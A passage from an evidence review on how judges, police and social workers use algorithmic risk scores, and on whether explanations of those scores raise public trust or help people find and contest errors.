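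*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared Allegheny screeners who saw the same scores for reports with the same characteristics. Senior screeners consistently sent more of these reports for investigation than junior and temporary staff did. A family's chance of being investigated therefore depends partly on who answers the phone, and the family could not learn this from a published formula or an explanation of the score.

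Even with this variation, the tool seems to have narrowed racial gaps. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found smaller differences between Black and white children in investigations and removals after the county introduced it. Eiermann, in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, examined more than a million investigations in 121 American counties. Where agencies adopted such tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among high-risk children. These results are the opposite of those from overrides in Kentucky's courts, so we can't assume that officials' discretion always makes a tool's effects more equal or always makes them less equal.

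### Police and crime forecasts

Most evidence on how police use forecasts comes from researchers who observed them at work. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva spent 31 months with the Dutch police while the force introduced a system that predicted where crimes would occur. Intelligence officers had to pass its predictions on to police managers, and at first they simply relayed them. Later they began to interpret the predictions but could not find out why the system had picked a place, and they eventually replaced the predictions with their own judgement.

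This is the clearest case in which the lack of an explanation changed how police used a tool. Managers kept receiving what looked like an algorithm's output, when much of it was the intelligence officers' opinion. With an interpretable model, the officers could at least have checked their interpretations against the factors it used. Nobody tried such a model, so the study cannot show whether patrols would have prevented more crime with one.

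Police resisted forecasts for reasons besides opacity. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a large American police department and a criminal court, and found that staff in both places dragged their feet or obscured the data the software used, because they feared losing their skills and being watched by managers. A chart of a patrol map's main factors will not win over an officer who suspects that the map is a way to track his car.

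Officers can also understand a score's purpose and still use it for something else. The Chicago police once kept a list of people predicted to be most at risk of involvement in gun violence, meant partly to guide preventive visits. Jessica Saunders and colleagues compared 426 people on an early version with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers concluded that officers had received little guidance on how to use the list, and some apparently used it to look for suspects.

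### The missing trial of explanations

In all of these trials and records, the groups differed in whether officials had a score. No published field trial appears to have given every official the score and randomly varied whether it came with an explanation. The Dutch experiment with 124 officers did vary the explanation, but it used fictional burglaries and robberies.

The closest evidence about judges comes from a small, artificial study. Eight sitting state judges were asked to think aloud as they considered recommendations from a pretrial risk tool, which came with counterfactual explanations. At first the judges thought the altered facts in the explanations were real. Once they understood that the facts were hypothetical, they ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. Such explanations may therefore not help judges, even if a defence lawyer could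 use them to contest an error.

A randomized trial would be fairly easy to set up in a system like Utah's, where software produces the PSA and judges read it on a screen. Courts already have to print the nine factor results, so the software could add the points for each factor to a random half of reports. Finding enough cases would be harder. If decisions varied as much as they did in Dane County, a trial would need about 25,000 cases per group to have a good chance of detecting a two-percentage-point change in the share of wrong decisions. In Utah, where judges released far fewer people without cash bail, about 7,000 per group would be enough.

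Such a trial could also record outcomes that occur sooner than a rearrest and are not subject to selective labels, such as how often a judge mentions a particular factor and how often someone finds and corrects a wrong entry. An explanation might double the number of corrected forms without changing the judge's error rate. None of the existing trials measured that effect.

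## Surveys and experiments with the people subject to decisions

The field trials varied what judges and social workers saw but did not vary how defendants and families could respond. Most evidence about people subject to these decisions comes from surveys that ask members of the public to imagine a decision and rate how much they trust it.

### A Dutch crime-reporting tool

The Dutch police have an online tool for people who think a web shop has cheated them, which advises them whether to file a report. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues tested explanations of this advice in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), using a mock version of the tool and two representative samples. Every participant received the same recommendation and then decided whether to file.

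The first experiment, with 717 people, compared a procedural explanation (how the algorithm works), a rationale (why it gave this advice) and a combination of the two. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, added instructions on how people could get the result they wanted. An earlier summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), calls the first effect "major" and the second "limited but real".

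They also report little difference between the kinds of explanation. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, an account of the project's first study, differs somewhat, reporting a substantial effect for the rationale and only a small one for the procedural explanation. The difference matters because only a rationale gives people information about their own case that they can check.

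According to the university, 72 per cent of real users whom the tool advised not to report filed a report anyway. In the experiment, only 9.4 per cent of participants did so after reading a rationale. The figures are hardly comparable, since the real users had probably lost money and the participants had not. When the university published the figures, nobody knew whether real users would respond as strongly to the new explanations.

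A drop of that size would be good only if the advice were nearly always right. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people advised not to report are victims of fraud. The police hear from 36 of them if 72 per cent ignore the advice, but from only about five if 9.4 per cent do. One of the tool's reasons is that the buyer has not waited long enough, which the buyer can check against the order date. Another is that police records list the shop as trustworthy. If those records are wrong, the discouraged complaint may be the evidence that would have corrected them.

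Police staff viewed the tool less favorably than the public did. ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algoritmization in the Police* (2023), a poster from the same project, reports that employees did not find the tool's advice relevant to their work.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two less friendly situations, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible did, but the effects were not consistent across the two situations. Access may still help a person's defence more than an explanation would, because an expert would need it to challenge the algorithm.

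### Officers and algorithms in Britain

In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021) asked 642 people in the UK to read about a police decision. In one version a sergeant stopped and searched some suspicious men, and in the other an inspector sent extra officers to a crime hotspot. The officer relied either on experience or on an algorithm, and the action either succeeded or failed. Nobody received an explanation of the algorithm.

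The table shows average trust in the decision. A score of 0 is the average for the whole sample, and most people score within about 0.8 points of it.

| | Officer's own judgement | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Extra officers in a hotspot | 0.19 | −0.41 |

The algorithm therefore lost trust only when it directed officers to an area. Hobson and colleagues suggest that the British public knows about bias in stop and search and may be more willing to let a machine make those decisions. Their abstract states that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair, but overall fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the officer and the algorithm.

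Trust depended more on whether the action worked than on whether an officer or an algorithm made the decision. It was 0.46 points higher when the action worked, while the overall gap between officer and algorithm was 0.31 points. Participants also thought a successful decision was less biased than an unsuccessful one, although the officer had made the same choice with the same information. Those who read about an algorithm succeeding were then more supportive of police algorithms in general. A police force could presumably win support by publicising its successes, whatever its tool's error rate.

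### Unfavourable court rulings

In a more recent experiment, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI, according to a November 2026 press release (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*). Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

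On seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Both figures are above the midpoint, so on average people still leaned towards appealing.

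A general account of how an AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 for the more specific explanation, even though it contains nothing about whether the court decided this person's case correctly. That could be reasonable if the general account gave people good grounds to think the system reliable. The researchers think explanations make people feel respected, which they say accounts for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. Those percentages are less certain than the main result, because researchers can randomly assign an explanation but not a feeling of respect.

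### Reassuring and informative explanations

If almost any explanation raises trust, an agency cannot use trust to tell a good explanation from a poor one. A poor explanation may even raise trust more. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes a 2016 study by René Kizilcec of an algorithmic grading system. Explaining the grading procedure tended to raise trust, but adding details of the calculation lowered it. Rodríguez, the New York prisoner with a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, needed that kind of detail, but a parole board that chose its explanations by surveying prisoners' trust might have left it out.

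Appeal rates are just as ambiguous. An explanation can reduce appeals by helping people see that a decision was right, or merely by making them feel better about it. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and 60 per cent of the whole group appeal without an explanation. A reassuring explanation lowers the rate to 45 per cent, whether or not the ruling was right. An informative explanation raises it to 80 per cent among those wrongly ruled against and lowers it to 30 per cent among the rest.

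| | No explanation | Reassuring | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | 48 | 36 | 24 |
| All appeals | 60 | 45 | 40 |

Compared with no explanation, the reassuring explanation leaves three more wrong rulings unchallenged and the informative one leaves four fewer, but the two would look much alike in a survey of intentions. The Dutch and Irish researchers do not report varying whether the decision was correct, so their results fit either column. An experiment with mistakes planted in half the cases could distinguish the two.

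### Reasons as part of fair treatment

Defenders of explanations can reply that authorities owe people reasons whatever the effect on accuracy. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) argue in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that contesting a ruling helps correct errors and also respects the dignity of litigants, either as rational people who can judge an argument or as people whose relationship with others matters. On this view, the court owed Loomis an account of his score even if his sentence would have been the same.

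Research on procedural justice (how fairly an authority makes decisions and treats people) gives the reply some support. Hobson and colleagues summarise studies in which people tended to accept police decisions that went against them if they believed officers had decided in the right way.

The argument is convincing, but it requires honest reasons. If a court gives a defendant a plausible story unrelated to his score, he may feel respected, but the court has not treated him as someone who can judge an argument. Facts about the model are not always enough either. Kolarova and Schmude argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2025) that people also need to know why a system's rules are acceptable. For instance, the shoplifter's column of points does not justify making him report weekly.

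People also want a chance to contest decisions. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) warns that an explanation without a way to contest the decision may not give people a voice. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

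That is awkward for laws that rely on a human overseer to reassure the public. Direct contact with a person may be different. Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of live chat with human and AI operators*, found that people reporting crime online preferred a human to a chatbot and could more easily recognise fair treatment in a human's behaviour.

Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who led the Dutch experiments, found in her doctoral research that public bodies often improve their algorithms because they have to account for them, according to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*. Explanations may therefore also have a benefit that surveys of the people who receive them would not detect.

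### Finding errors and winning challenges

No published experiment appears to have given explanations to a random half of real defendants and then counted how many found a mistake, challenged the decision or won. But there are good theoretical reasons to doubt that standard explanations would help them much.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find wrong data, because the change that would alter the result may not involve the wrong entry. The shoplifter could truthfully be told that a different age would have changed his result, when the mistake on his form is the missed hearing.

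Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make an agency reverse a decision by its own standards. Suppose the agency wants to detain people when

*p*(*x*) > τ,

where *x* is the person's true record, *p*(*x*) is the real chance of rearrest for people with that record, and τ is the highest risk the agency will accept. In practice, it has only the recorded facts and a model's estimate of *p*, and either can be wrong. If LIME shows that extra arrests lower a defendant's score, he can reasonably conclude that the model is wrong about somebody with a similar record. He cannot conclude that it is wrong about him.

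Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence:

- A fact in the record is wrong, as on Rodríguez's form.
- The agency has overlooked a fact that settles the matter, such as Angela Lipps's proof that she was in Tennessee.
- Equally good models disagree about the person, as two of the Florida rule lists did about 19-year-old Daniel.

The last is the most contentious. When many models perform almost as well as the best one, a large share of defendants could probably find one that gives them a favorable result, and a court could hardly reverse every such decision. But it could still give the score little weight because the models disagree.

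*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) provides the closest evidence on who wins legal disputes about algorithms. It reviews 168 disputes between 2012 and 2025, in employment, housing, criminal justice and other fields. Stewart recorded how specific an explanation the challengers had received and whether they had obtained evidence about the system, such as its outputs or comparable cases. Settlements of at least $50,000 counted as wins.

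| Explanation received | Won, with evidence | Won, without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Among challengers with evidence, the quality of the explanation made no visible difference to the outcome. Challengers without evidence nearly always lost, even the four with specific explanations.

These figures cannot show that having evidence causes people to win. Lawyers decline cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily in strong ones, as Stewart acknowledges. One person did all the coding and, in borderline cases, counted challengers as having evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim. Strong cases were therefore more likely to be placed in that group. The totals also differ slightly between tables.

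Stewart seems to misdescribe at least one case, listing *People v. Wakefield* as a ruling that required disclosure of DNA software's source code. In that case, New York's highest court allowed evidence from the software without disclosure of the code.

Stewart proposes that, after an adverse decision, people be allowed to test the system with up to 50 altered versions of their record. Huang and Grote suggest a similarly limited number of tries. The idea is promising because the person, not the agency, chooses what to test. But nobody seems to have tried it with prisoners or defendants, and Stewart accepts that most people would probably need professional help.

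In court, that help usually comes from a lawyer. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders, notes that challenges may come from third parties who represent the person, and may target a whole system as well as a single output. A survey that asks defendants whether they understood an explanation could therefore miss the explanation's main use, which is to help their lawyers challenge the decision or the system.

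### The people whom police stop most

The surveys provide the least evidence about the people with the most at stake. Hobson's sample included only 29 Black respondents, or three or four for each of the eight versions of the story. Two-thirds of the participants were women, although the police mostly stop men. The results cannot show whether Black Londoners who have been searched several times would also trust an algorithm as much as a sergeant.

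Even a representative sample can include too few people who have been arrested to compare one explanation with another. If 2 per cent of adults had been arrested in the past year, a sample of 1,005 would contain about 20 of them.

People may also react differently to the same explanation depending on their experience with the police. Someone who has never been arrested might find it reassuring that a score depends mainly on prior arrests. Someone from a heavily patrolled district might read the same sentence as proof that the police are counting their own past stops against him. His trust would fall, even though he might understand the model better than the first person.

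Imagined encounters also leave out the fear of jail, the cost of a lawyer and the deadline for an appeal. A person who rates their intention to appeal at 5 out of 7 may never do so, and a real defendant who has lost his job may fight much harder than he would have predicted. Public defenders' offices could help researchers study real appeals by giving a random half of their clients a full breakdown of the score and recording which errors clients found and what the court did about them.
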